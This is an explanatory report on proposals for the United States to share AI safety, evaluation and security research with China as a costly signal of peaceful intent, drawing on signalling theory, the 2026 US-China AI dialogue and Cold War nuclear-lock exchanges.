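# Sharing AI safety research with rival states to show peaceful intent

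## What the proposal is and where it comes from

This international security proposal would have a government that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) share with a rival government some of its methods for keeping AI systems under control, testing them for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Most writers have in mind the United States sharing with China. Supporters hope this would lower the risk of AI disasters that cross borders, and some also hope it would convince the rival that the sender wants safety and not dominance. Their main precedent is the United States' willingness during the Cold War to share with the Soviet Union the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sceptics doubt that sharing the research is enough of a sacrifice to prove the sender's intentions. They also fear that it would pass on capability or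 let the rival deploy AI sooner.

### The security dilemma in AI

A state needs to reassure its rival because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma: the steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe, the other responds in kind, and both can end up worse off although neither meant any harm. Suppose officials in Washington fear Chinese AI models that can break into American networks. To keep American laboratories ahead, they limit China's access to the chips that train large models. They see this as defence, but to Chinese leaders it looks like a plan to keep China permanently weaker, and the American models it protects can find holes in Chinese networks as easily as they can patch American ones. So Chinese leaders invest heavily in domestic chips and data centres, which they also see as defence. Washington now sees a rival mobilising its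 industry to overtake the United States, and concludes that the controls were right and should be tighter. This can happen even if neither government wants dominance, as long as neither can rule out that the other does.

Something close to this happened in one week of November 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, just back from a cordial summit in Shenzhen, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the second-tier American chips they could still buy, because China was trying to build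 its own supply.

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) describes where the cycle could lead. It argues that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, attack the choke points of the semiconductor supply chain, or merge the country's AI industry into one national champion. Beijing could also build a five- or ten-gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner did not think Chinese leaders saw AI this way yet. Their argument is a forecast about perceptions, and they quote no Chinese official in support, so it is best read as a plausible account of the danger, not a report of Chinese thinking.

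A government may also fear that its rival is reckless, even if it doesn't think the rival seeks dominance. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and safeguards will assume it has given up on safety in order to win. His paper, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), was written as the two governments prepared to open talks. A government can have either fear without the other, so an exchange of safety research that eases the fear of recklessness may do little to ease the fear of dominance.

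### What a state could share, and three reasons to do it

Safety research here means three kinds of technique. Alignment techniques make an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers set. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used alignment technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like those rated highly. Evaluation techniques test a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An evaluator might give a model hacking tasks of rising difficulty and record how far it gets. Security techniques protect models, data and computing sites from theft, tampering or unauthorised use. For example, a developer might require two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model), so that a spy on the staff cannot steal them alone.

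American officials could have quite different reasons for giving their Chinese counterparts a test of whether an AI model can help someone design a new pathogen.

One possible reason to share the research is American safety. A Chinese model that helps a terrorist make a virus endangers people in the United States as well as in China. Sharing a safety test reduces that danger if Chinese developers run it, find a problem and fix it, whatever they think of Washington.

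Or the Americans might share the test to learn how much work Chinese scientists have already done on the problem. Scientists who have worked on it will ask sharper questions about the test. Sheehan reports that such dialogues often make it very clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. If the Americans learn this, sharing the test will have been useful even if no Chinese laboratory ever uses it.

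The remaining reason for sharing is to show benign intent. This succeeds only if the shared research leads Chinese leaders to think it somewhat less likely that the United States means to dominate them. Here the sender is conveying information about its own aims, rather than about biology or software.

Proposals often mix these motives because a single meeting could serve all of them, but an exchange can also serve one without the others. A quiet transfer between two laboratories could make Chinese systems safer without reassuring the Chinese leadership, if no one there hears of it. The motive also affects what a government would share. For safety, it would share whatever the rival most lacks. For learning, it might need to share very little. For reassurance, it has to share something that a hostile government would have kept back.

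This report is about reassurance, but the other two motives matter because they change how the receiver interprets the shared research. Even a United States bent on dominance would prefer that Chinese models not start a pandemic, so Beijing can explain the pathogen test entirely by American self-interest, without concluding anything about American goodwill. Beijing may also see technical meetings as a way of collecting intelligence, and it will be partly right if the Americans are there to learn. Self-interest does make the research easier to trust, because a receiver has less reason to fear that what is shared is defective or sabotaged when the sender plainly gains if it works.

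### From the nuclear lock to the AI proposals

The idea entered AI policy by analogy with nuclear weapons. In 2020 Jason Matheny, then director of a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", named after the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a congressionally created advisory body that included Matheny, recommended that the United States share some techniques with Russia and China. The analogy supports sharing for self-protection better than sharing for reassurance, because a lock on a Soviet warhead would make Americans safer even if Moscow did not see the offer as a sign of peaceful intent.

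*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, applies the nuclear analogy to AI cautiously. It argues that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer for its own protection. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped nuclear cooperation, and the lack of such contact hindered it with China and Pakistan, so the commentary argues that American experts should start meeting their Chinese counterparts now. It does not recommend giving China safety techniques, because many of them could also make Chinese systems more capable or encourage riskier uses.

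RAND considers non-technical subjects safer to discuss. Officials could compare frameworks for managing risk, define "red lines" at which a system's abilities or behaviour call for greater concern, or trade lessons on how to run a national safety institute. The United States would learn from China on some of these. All three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers had discussed without settling on a design. RAND does mention trust as a benefit, but it means trust between experts who meet repeatedly, which makes later cooperation possible. It does not claim that Chinese leaders would revise their view of American intentions.

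Brundage and Werner want the United States to "reassure Beijing that the US does not mean to destabilize their authority", and they expect a reassured Chinese leadership to have more room for precautions when developing and deploying AI. They mainly propose that the two countries cooperate on guardrails to keep either side's systems from causing catastrophe, and that they make commitments each can check, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They also want Washington to pay for security work that benefits everyone, such as fixing flaws in open-source software at scale, as a sign that it is not racing recklessly towards an AI war. On research itself, they ask only for "a commitment to sharing lessons learned where appropriate". They reject the rule that states should compete on all capabilities and share all safety work, because capabilities and safety work are too entangled in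 practice.

Brundage and Werner most want to keep Beijing from suspecting that the United States is using AI to stir up dissent inside China. Sharing a better pathogen test does not address that suspicion, since a government could hand over every evaluation it owns and still run influence operations. Repairing open-source code comes a little closer, because it gives up security holes that an attacker would value in software that Chinese organisations also run. Even a reader who accepts their case for reassurance would need a separate argument that sharing safety techniques provides it.

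Sheehan's proposal of July 2026 is the most specific about what to exchange. He suggests limited, strategic sharing of news about emerging threats and good practice in detecting and reducing dangerous capabilities. Approaches to testing would be among the most valuable things to share, such as tests of whether a model can discover novel pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator's control. The more sensitive material would go through the government dialogue, and the rest through Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts. If direct technical exchange proved too risky, the two sides could instead discuss their general approach to testing.

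He expects sharing to benefit both countries by making their systems safer and improving mutual awareness. American work on frontier safety has a longer history, but China has spent four years building a system of model registration, testing and technical standards, and future advances in testing may well come from Chinese laboratories. He hopes sharing will build confidence that the rival understands the risks, but he does not present it as reassurance about the rival's intentions.

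The three proposals recommend overlapping activities for different purposes. RAND and Sheehan favor sharing or talks as a way to be safer and better informed. Brundage and Werner want to change Beijing's view of the United States, and sharing techniques is only a small part of their plan for doing so. None of the three argues step by step that sharing safety research would by itself convince a suspicious rival of peaceful intent.

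### The official US-China talks

The United States and China held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, as TAG24 noted in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent spoke at the time of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

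On 24 September 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, chaired it. During Xi's state visit to Washington the same week, the two countries agreed to establish a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese version of the agreement. The White House called the regular dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. American officials described the November meeting as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls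 US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but by the Chinese count it would be the second.

The same two officials who bargain over trade now lead the talks on AI, which matters for any exchange of techniques. Sheehan warns against letting China offer more safety in return for looser controls on chips, and advises the United States to walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that keeping chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

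Sharing appears in the official plans only as an expectation. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China would "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). "Best practices" is vague and could cover anything from a working test suite to a slide presentation. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the dialogue aimed to protect against the technology's risks and to prevent misunderstandings. The second aim is the closest the official language comes to reassurance.

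Chinese previews emphasized other topics. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, listed three directions for the November dialogue: a common grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents each side must report and how fast, and including AI in wider exchanges with more countries. It did not mention transferring techniques.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, from the Taiwanese group that publishes the *United Daily News*. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was still proposing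 that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unconfirmed whether the round went ahead as planned. Published accounts of the talks before that round describe exchanges of views, an agreed incident channel and a spoken understanding on military AI, but none describes either government giving the other a safety technique.

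## When a gesture of good intent is believed

Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40% chance that the United States is security-seeking, meaning it wants only to be safe. They see a 60% chance that it is dominance-seeking and would exploit their trust to gain power over them. The United States then gives them a valuable safety technique. How far they should revise the 40% depends on how likely each kind of American government was to share it.

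Chinese leaders might think that, of 100 possible American governments, 40 seek security and 60 seek dominance. If 80% of the security-seekers and 60% of the dominance-seekers would share a safety technique, then 32 security-seekers and 36 dominance-seekers would share it. Seeing it shared would raise the leaders' belief that they face a security-seeker from 40% to only about 47% (32 out of 68). If sharing meant giving up so much that only 50% of the security-seekers and 5% of the dominance-seekers would do it, then 20 security-seekers and 3 dominance-seekers would share, and that belief would rise to about 87% (20 out of 23).

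This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. For the expensive gift it reads:

$$P(\text{security-seeking} \mid \text{gift}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.05} \approx 0.87$$

How much a gift raises belief depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 10 to 1 for the gift that requires more sacrifice and 4 to 3 for the other. The rule also applies when a gift is withheld, so if Washington could have made either gift and didn't, Chinese belief in its good intent should fall to about 25%. A gift that most governments would make therefore does little to raise belief, though withholding it lowers belief considerably.

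### What a gesture has to cost

Statements that a peaceful state and a hostile one would both make are cheap talk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest note that private diplomatic assurances are the usual example of cheap talk, but add that if American officials stress the same peaceful aims year after year, a rival may come to think them somewhat more likely to be sincere.

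A costly signal is harder to fake because a dominance-seeking state would lose too much by imitating it. To fully distinguish security-seeking states from dominance-seeking ones, a gesture has to meet what theorists call a separating condition. A security-seeking state must lose less by making the gesture than it gains from being trusted, or it won't make it. A dominance-seeking state must lose more than it gains from being trusted, or it will make the gesture too and the receiver will learn nothing. If being trusted is worth 10 to both, a gesture meets the condition if the security-seeker loses 6 by making it and the dominance-seeker loses 15.

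A state seeking dominance often gains more from its rival's trust than a state seeking security does. Both get peace, but the dominance-seeking state can also take advantage of a less vigilant rival.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show how much damage this does. The sender is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that it can get what it wants from everyone else indefinitely. Before it gains that advantage, it can give something up to show goodwill. The receiver sees this and decides whether to start a preventive war. Suppose each side would lose 10 in the war, and the advantage is worth 30 to a sender that would exploit it and nothing to one that wouldn't. A security-seeking sender will give up as much as 10 for trust, since it would lose that much in the war. A dominance-seeking sender will give up as much as 40, because trust lets it both avoid the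 war and gain the advantage. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the dominance-seeking sender is therefore far more than the security-seeking sender would accept.

The result is the same with other numbers. If the prize has any value and both kinds of sender lose the same amount by making the gesture, it can't separate them, however large the loss. A gesture can separate them only if the dominance-seeker loses more by making it, and that depends on the kind of loss.

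### Paying in advance and paying for cheating

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by arranging to suffer later if they break a commitment, typically because voters at home would punish them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) adds two more. Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them later, depending on its conduct. For example, bomb shelters cost money now but reduce a country's losses if it goes to war.

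Fearon and Quek were writing about signals in general, including threats. A signal's value as reassurance depends on whether its cost varies with the sender's later behavior. Sunk and installment costs do not vary this way, so a dominance-seeking state that has paid for a summit or a joint laboratory has as much incentive to target its rival as before.

A tied-hands commitment reduces a state's incentive to exploit its advantage by penalizing it for doing so. Suppose the sender in Patell and Guest's game loses 35 if it exploits its advantage, and nothing if it doesn't. The sender would gain only 30 by exploiting it, so neither kind of sender would do so, and both would willingly make the commitment. The receiver still can't tell which kind of state it faces, but it no longer needs to. If the penalty were 25, the dominance-seeker would make the same commitment and break it.

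The penalty for breaking a promise therefore has to outweigh the gain, and Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties would. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States gains from it. Foreign governments may be unable to punish a country that dominates them. Even a huge financial penalty could seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

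They see more promise in escrow, in which the United States would place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. An aggressive United States might take the assets back by force, so the holder would have to be ready to destroy them at the first sign of an attack. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. If a participant notified the United Nations Security Council of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off.

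A change of leadership can undo the reassurance a gesture provides. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) points out that leaders who are content with the world as it is cannot bind their successors, or guarantee that they won't change their own minds. Patell and Guest add that power may change a government, so a rival may expect American aims to harden as dominance comes within reach. In their model, the rival refrains from war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, a rival that sees more than a 10% chance of a change will fight, even if it is certain that the present leaders are sincere.

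### Paying in lost power

A state can also make its good intent believable by giving up some of its ability to do harm. Charles Glaser, an American international relations scholar, treats arms policy as evidence of motive in this way. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) summarises the gestures that he, Jervis and others have in mind: cutting military spending, passing up easy chances to expand, or buying mainly defensive weapons. A navy that scraps its landing ships can no longer invade by sea, which ruins a conqueror's plans but matters much less to a country that never meant to invade.

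The receiver has to be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when the two look different, and when defence has the advantage. Before the First World War, the two looked the same at sea. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while British superiority would not bring Britain any closer to Berlin. German leaders knew that in any quarrel Britain could threaten their colonies and trade.

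AI models resemble the British fleet in this respect. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models are easy to convert from civilian to military use, which makes it hard to tell why a state is building them.

Giving up power is dangerous for a security-seeking state too, since its rival may take advantage. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, therefore see a "Goldilocks problem". A gesture large enough to be convincing is too risky for even well-intentioned states when they are afraid, but when they feel safe, it carries so little risk that ill-intentioned states make it too. Offensive realists think conditions in between almost never occur.

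Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concluded that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. In his model, two states meet twice, and each time both choose at once whether to cooperate or compete. The stakes of the first meeting can be larger or smaller than those of the second. Yoder and Haynes illustrate the payoffs with points. Either kind of state gets 0 if both compete and −1 if it cooperates while the other competes. A security-seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator. For a dominance-seeker, these two payoffs are reversed.

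These points determine which first meetings would separate the two kinds of state. Let *a* be the stakes of the first meeting as a multiple of the second's, and *t* the chance each side gives that the other is security-seeking. A dominance-seeker that competes at once can expect 2*ta* from the first meeting and nothing from the second, because it has revealed that it seeks dominance. If it cooperates first, it can expect *a*(2*t* − 1) from the first meeting and 2*t* from the second, when it exploits a partner it has fooled. Competing at once is better if *a* is greater than 2*t*.

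A security-seeker's expected payoff is *a*(3*t* − 1) + 2*t* if it cooperates and *ta* if it competes. When *t* is below one half, cooperating is better if *a* is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

That upper limit is always above the lower one, so some suitable first meeting exists no matter how little the two sides trust each other. This is Kydd's answer to the offensive realists. With trust at 40%, the first meeting's stakes can be anywhere from 0.8 to 4 times those of the second. With trust at 10%, they must be between 0.20 and 0.25 times those of the second. No government can measure the stakes of a negotiation that finely, so for very distrustful states Kydd's assurance is less useful in practice than in the model.

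Kydd's hopeful conclusion and Patell and Guest's gloomy one are compatible, because the dominance-seekers in their models give up different things. In Kydd's model, a dominance-seeker that cooperates passes up a chance to exploit its rival now. In Patell and Guest's game, a dominance-seeker that sinks costs has nothing to exploit yet, so the gesture costs it money but doesn't reduce what it could win. To be convincing, a gesture should require a dominance-seeker to give up some of what it wants. Whether sharing AI safety research does that depends on the technique.

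### How people read the signals

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and told each one which kind of state to play. Each player also knew the chance that the partner was security-seeking, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes in the first round ranged from one fifth to twice those in the second. Between rounds, the players guessed what kind of partner they had, earning 50 cents if they were right.

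Higher-stakes gestures were better evidence of good intent, as the theory predicts. Security-seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. The players' trust also rose more after a higher-stakes gesture.

Yet reassurance failed far more often than the model predicts. Among pairs of security-seeking players, second-round cooperation peaked at just over 40%, at middling stakes. Even among pairs that began with the highest trust, it peaked at 54%, although the model predicts 100%. Among those that began with the lowest trust, 60% to 80% failed to cooperate at middling stakes.

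Many security-seekers refused to cooperate in the first round when cooperating would have benefited them. After seeing a partner cooperate, these refusers raised their trust by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated. They also judged their partners correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79%. Yoder and Haynes accept that trained officials might reason better than students. But the students knew exactly how much the other player gave up with each move, which officials do not.

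In diplomacy, the receiver has to judge how costly a gesture is to the sender, and that judgment depends on what the receiver already believes. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) criticises signalling models for treating costliness as a property of the gesture, regardless of how the receiver sees it. People tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. If so, one American gift could win over the Chinese officials who already half trusted Washington but not the suspicious ones, leaving the two groups further apart.

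Hostile acts also seem to carry more weight than friendly ones. In the *Quick on the Draw* survey experiment, Americans saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If the same is true of AI, a new export control could cancel the effect of sharing several safety techniques.

Leaders may be even less likely to change their minds when they decide in a group. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then revised them less in response to new information. Resolve means willingness to fight, so the result applies to goodwill only by analogy. But cabinets and politburos are groups, and they would already have formed impressions of a rival state before it shared any safety technique.

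Costs can still make a signal more credible. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds did so when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when it was low.

The evidence changes how to read the formal model. In the example of the expensive gift, 5% of dominance-seekers would make it, but the receiver can only guess at that figure. A Chinese official suspicious of Washington may suppose that 40% would, perhaps because he suspects a trick or thinks the technique was worthless. His trust then rises only from 40% to about 45%. An official who accepts the 5% figure but begins with just 10% trust would move to about 53%. Both remain doubtful, for different reasons. To persuade the first official, the sender has to show what it gave up by making the gift. The second already believes that the sender gave up a lot, and needs to see more such gifts.

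### Costly signals in AI

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny once directed, applies this theory to AI. It covers signals of every sort, including threats and declarations of values, and gives examples of each of the four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
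| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk | At once | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At once, with some of it recoverable | More interpretable models, work on standards, alternative system designs |

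Most of these examples would do little to show whether a state seeks security or dominance. A testing facility costs both kinds of state the same, and a government planning to dominate others with AI would also want its systems to work reliably. Accounting for chips looks better if foreigners can check the accounts, because a large training run would then be harder to hide. Even then, the government's main sacrifice is secrecy, and the money it spends on the accounts hardly matters.

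CSET warns that openness for the sake of signalling can conflict with privacy and security, and that a signal can have costs the sender didn't intend. For example, when Washington promotes "democratic AI", it may offend partners who don't share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. CSET also notes that private companies lead much of the work in AI and may weigh costs differently from their home governments. It recommends that officials practise with costly signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and competitors, so that each side learns how the other would interpret them.

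A rival may not distinguish companies from their governments. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by DeepMind, a British-based laboratory owned by Google, in which Chinese military researchers consistently linked the laboratory's abilities to American state power. If Chinese leaders still think this way, they could see an American company's gift, or its refusal to give one, as an act of the American government.

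Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance when the receiver is not sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can produce one, that the United States will get it first, or that Washington would use it against them. They may also expect any American lead to be temporary, so that reassurance needs to last only until they catch up. Reassurance is then much easier, because it only has to keep their fears below the point where they would take drastic action.

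Some invented numbers show how this could work. If each of the first two doubts has even odds, and the chance that Washington is dominance-seeking is 60%, as in the opening example, then the chance of American domination is 15%. Suppose Chinese leaders would act if that chance were above 10%. The gift that gave up little raised their trust to 47%, which lowers the chance of domination only to about 13%, so they still act. The gift that gave up a lot raised their trust to 87%, which lowers the chance to about 3%, so they don't act. If they had initially thought an American lead half as likely, the chance would have been below 10% before Washington offered anything.

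## What happened when nuclear safety techniques were offered to rivals

In September 1945, five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed winning Soviet trust by sharing control of the atomic bomb (*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, 1945). He wanted the United States to approach Moscow directly, with British support but without a large international conference. The Americans would stop making and improving bombs if the British and the Soviets did the same. They would lock away their existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use one without the others' consent. The three countries might also exchange later discoveries about civilian atomic power.

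Stimson feared that if the Americans kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious and work harder on a bomb of their own. As late as July, he had advised Truman to go slowly on disclosure until the Soviet Union put its proposed constitution into effect, but by September he thought Soviet leaders would resent any such condition. He accepted that his plan might bring the Soviet bomb, which in the end took just under four years, forward a little. Whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty mattered much less to him than whether it would be cooperative once it had the bomb. "The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," he wrote. He hoped that sharing would change Soviet leaders as well as reveal American intentions, though signalling theory deals only with the second effect.

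In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Robert Patterson backed Stimson's plan to approach Moscow directly, which the cabinet had discussed on 21 September. The plan was never tried. Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, preferred one by the science administrator Vannevar Bush, which sent the question to the United Nations. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, this spared them from dealing directly with Moscow on matters of substance.

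### Why some techniques reached a rival and others did not

In later decades American officials considered a much smaller offer, sharing devices and methods that stop nuclear weapons from going off by accident or falling into the wrong hands. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases and explain why some of these techniques reached the other country and others did not.

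| Receiver | Period | What the Americans shared | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | The idea of the permissive action link and the reasons for using one | Detailed designs |
| China | 1990–1999 | Ways of guarding and accounting for nuclear material | Advanced PALs |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Help with protecting sites and training staff | Advanced PALs |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Unclassified research on the safety and security of warheads | Classified warhead designs |

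The first PALs were little more than combination locks that interrupted a weapon's arming circuit, so the soldiers guarding it could not set it off without a code from their superiors. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech in Michigan, and American experts discussed them with Soviet counterparts at a conference. In Ding's account, this was enough information, because an engineer who knows that such a lock exists and what it is for can design one.

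Later PALs were much harder to explain. They accept several codes, shut down after too many wrong guesses, and sit deep inside the warhead so that a thief cannot wire around them. Installers have to know how a PAL will behave after a fire or a fall, and how to test it without making the weapon less reliable. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down.

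So engineers from the two countries have to meet, probably many times, and discuss the warhead that the lock goes into. The receiver has to reveal something about its own design to get useful advice, and the visiting engineer may let slip how his country's warheads work. Some methods reduce the danger, such as "negative guidance", in which an expert tells the other side when its ideas are wrong but volunteers none. Still, Ding concludes that countries can share complex devices only where their engineers already trust each other. American officials also worried, among other things, that a rival with better locks would keep its weapons at higher readiness.

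Such trust did exist with Russia. Ding traces it to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Each country had to let the other's weapons scientists drill and install instruments beside its nuclear device. People who had worked together on the experiment found it easier to discuss warhead safety six years later, when the two governments set up the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange.

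The Americans also had less to fear from teaching Russian scientists than Chinese ones, because the Russians already knew most of what the Americans knew. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China 45 (46 by a recent count), according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and took part in the exchanges with both countries, writes that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn".

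### The Chinese requests

Ding found that Chinese requests for advanced PALs went unanswered in the 1990s. According to Hecker, China had already asked for help with PALs in 1982, through Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos and the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was a weak argument, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to get them, and it counts China, which exploded one before the 1967 cutoff, in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state.

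In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues wrote a white paper on cooperation with China for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy. They thought China kept its weapons safe mainly through strict handling rules. Its warheads did not seem to be "one-point safe", meaning designed so that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at a single point would not set off a significant nuclear explosion. China also did not seem to use explosives that are harder to set off by accident. They also guessed that Russia might by then have helped China with PALs. If so, China had obtained the technique despite the American refusal, and the United States had been left out of the exchange.

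Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, that October. His hosts were particularly interested in working together on the safety and security built into weapons, and he recommended the subject to Curtis as one of four to start with. The State Department limited the first exchanges to non-proliferation and to safeguards, the methods for guarding and tracking nuclear material. Officials from six American agencies supervised the work. Steering groups met from 1995, workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating to Chinese officials how the safeguards could work as one system.

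Safeguards know-how did reach China, in the way Ding's theory would suggest. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories to study safeguards. Their leader, Sun Zuxun, had earlier spent a year doing physics at Los Alamos. They then set up accounting for nuclear material, starting with China's two nuclear power plants.

The warhead work fits the theory less well. Los Alamos scientists had been exchanging visits with Chinese weapons scientists for more than a decade, and by Hecker's account they got on well and wanted to do more. But their superiors in Washington stood in the way. Most of them worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker complains that the laboratories lost their close ties to the Chinese weapons scientists because the official programme left no room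 for them. Trust between engineers may be necessary for sharing a complex device, but it was not sufficient here, because the engineers did not make the decision. Hecker is partisan, since he had championed the exchange and his laboratory later came under suspicion, but his account of who blocked the warhead work is detailed and names the agencies.

The Cox Report ended the exchange. In 1998 the House of Representatives formed a committee under Republican congressman Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given missile technology to China. That autumn it widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information on the W88, an American submarine missile warhead. The committee's classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced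 American thermonuclear weapons. In March a *New York Times* article linked the suspected theft to Los Alamos, and the government dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, who was never charged with espionage.

Scholars at Stanford University judged that the report had some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and had probably saved time as a result. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also advised the government to assess the laboratories' foreign contacts separately, because of their potential value for safety. Congress and the agencies ignored that advice. The W88 information cannot have leaked through the exchange's joint projects, because they began two years after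 the informant came forward. For several years afterwards, American officials discouraged contact and the Chinese government cut off the Energy Department's laboratories.

The exchange carried a political risk that nobody had assessed in advance. With official approval, American scientists had shared methods for guarding nuclear material, but an unrelated scandal still ended the programme.

### What the receivers concluded about the United States

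Ding examines whether a technique reached the other country, but he does not ask whether the receiver then viewed American intentions more favorably. His cases offer only scattered evidence on that question.

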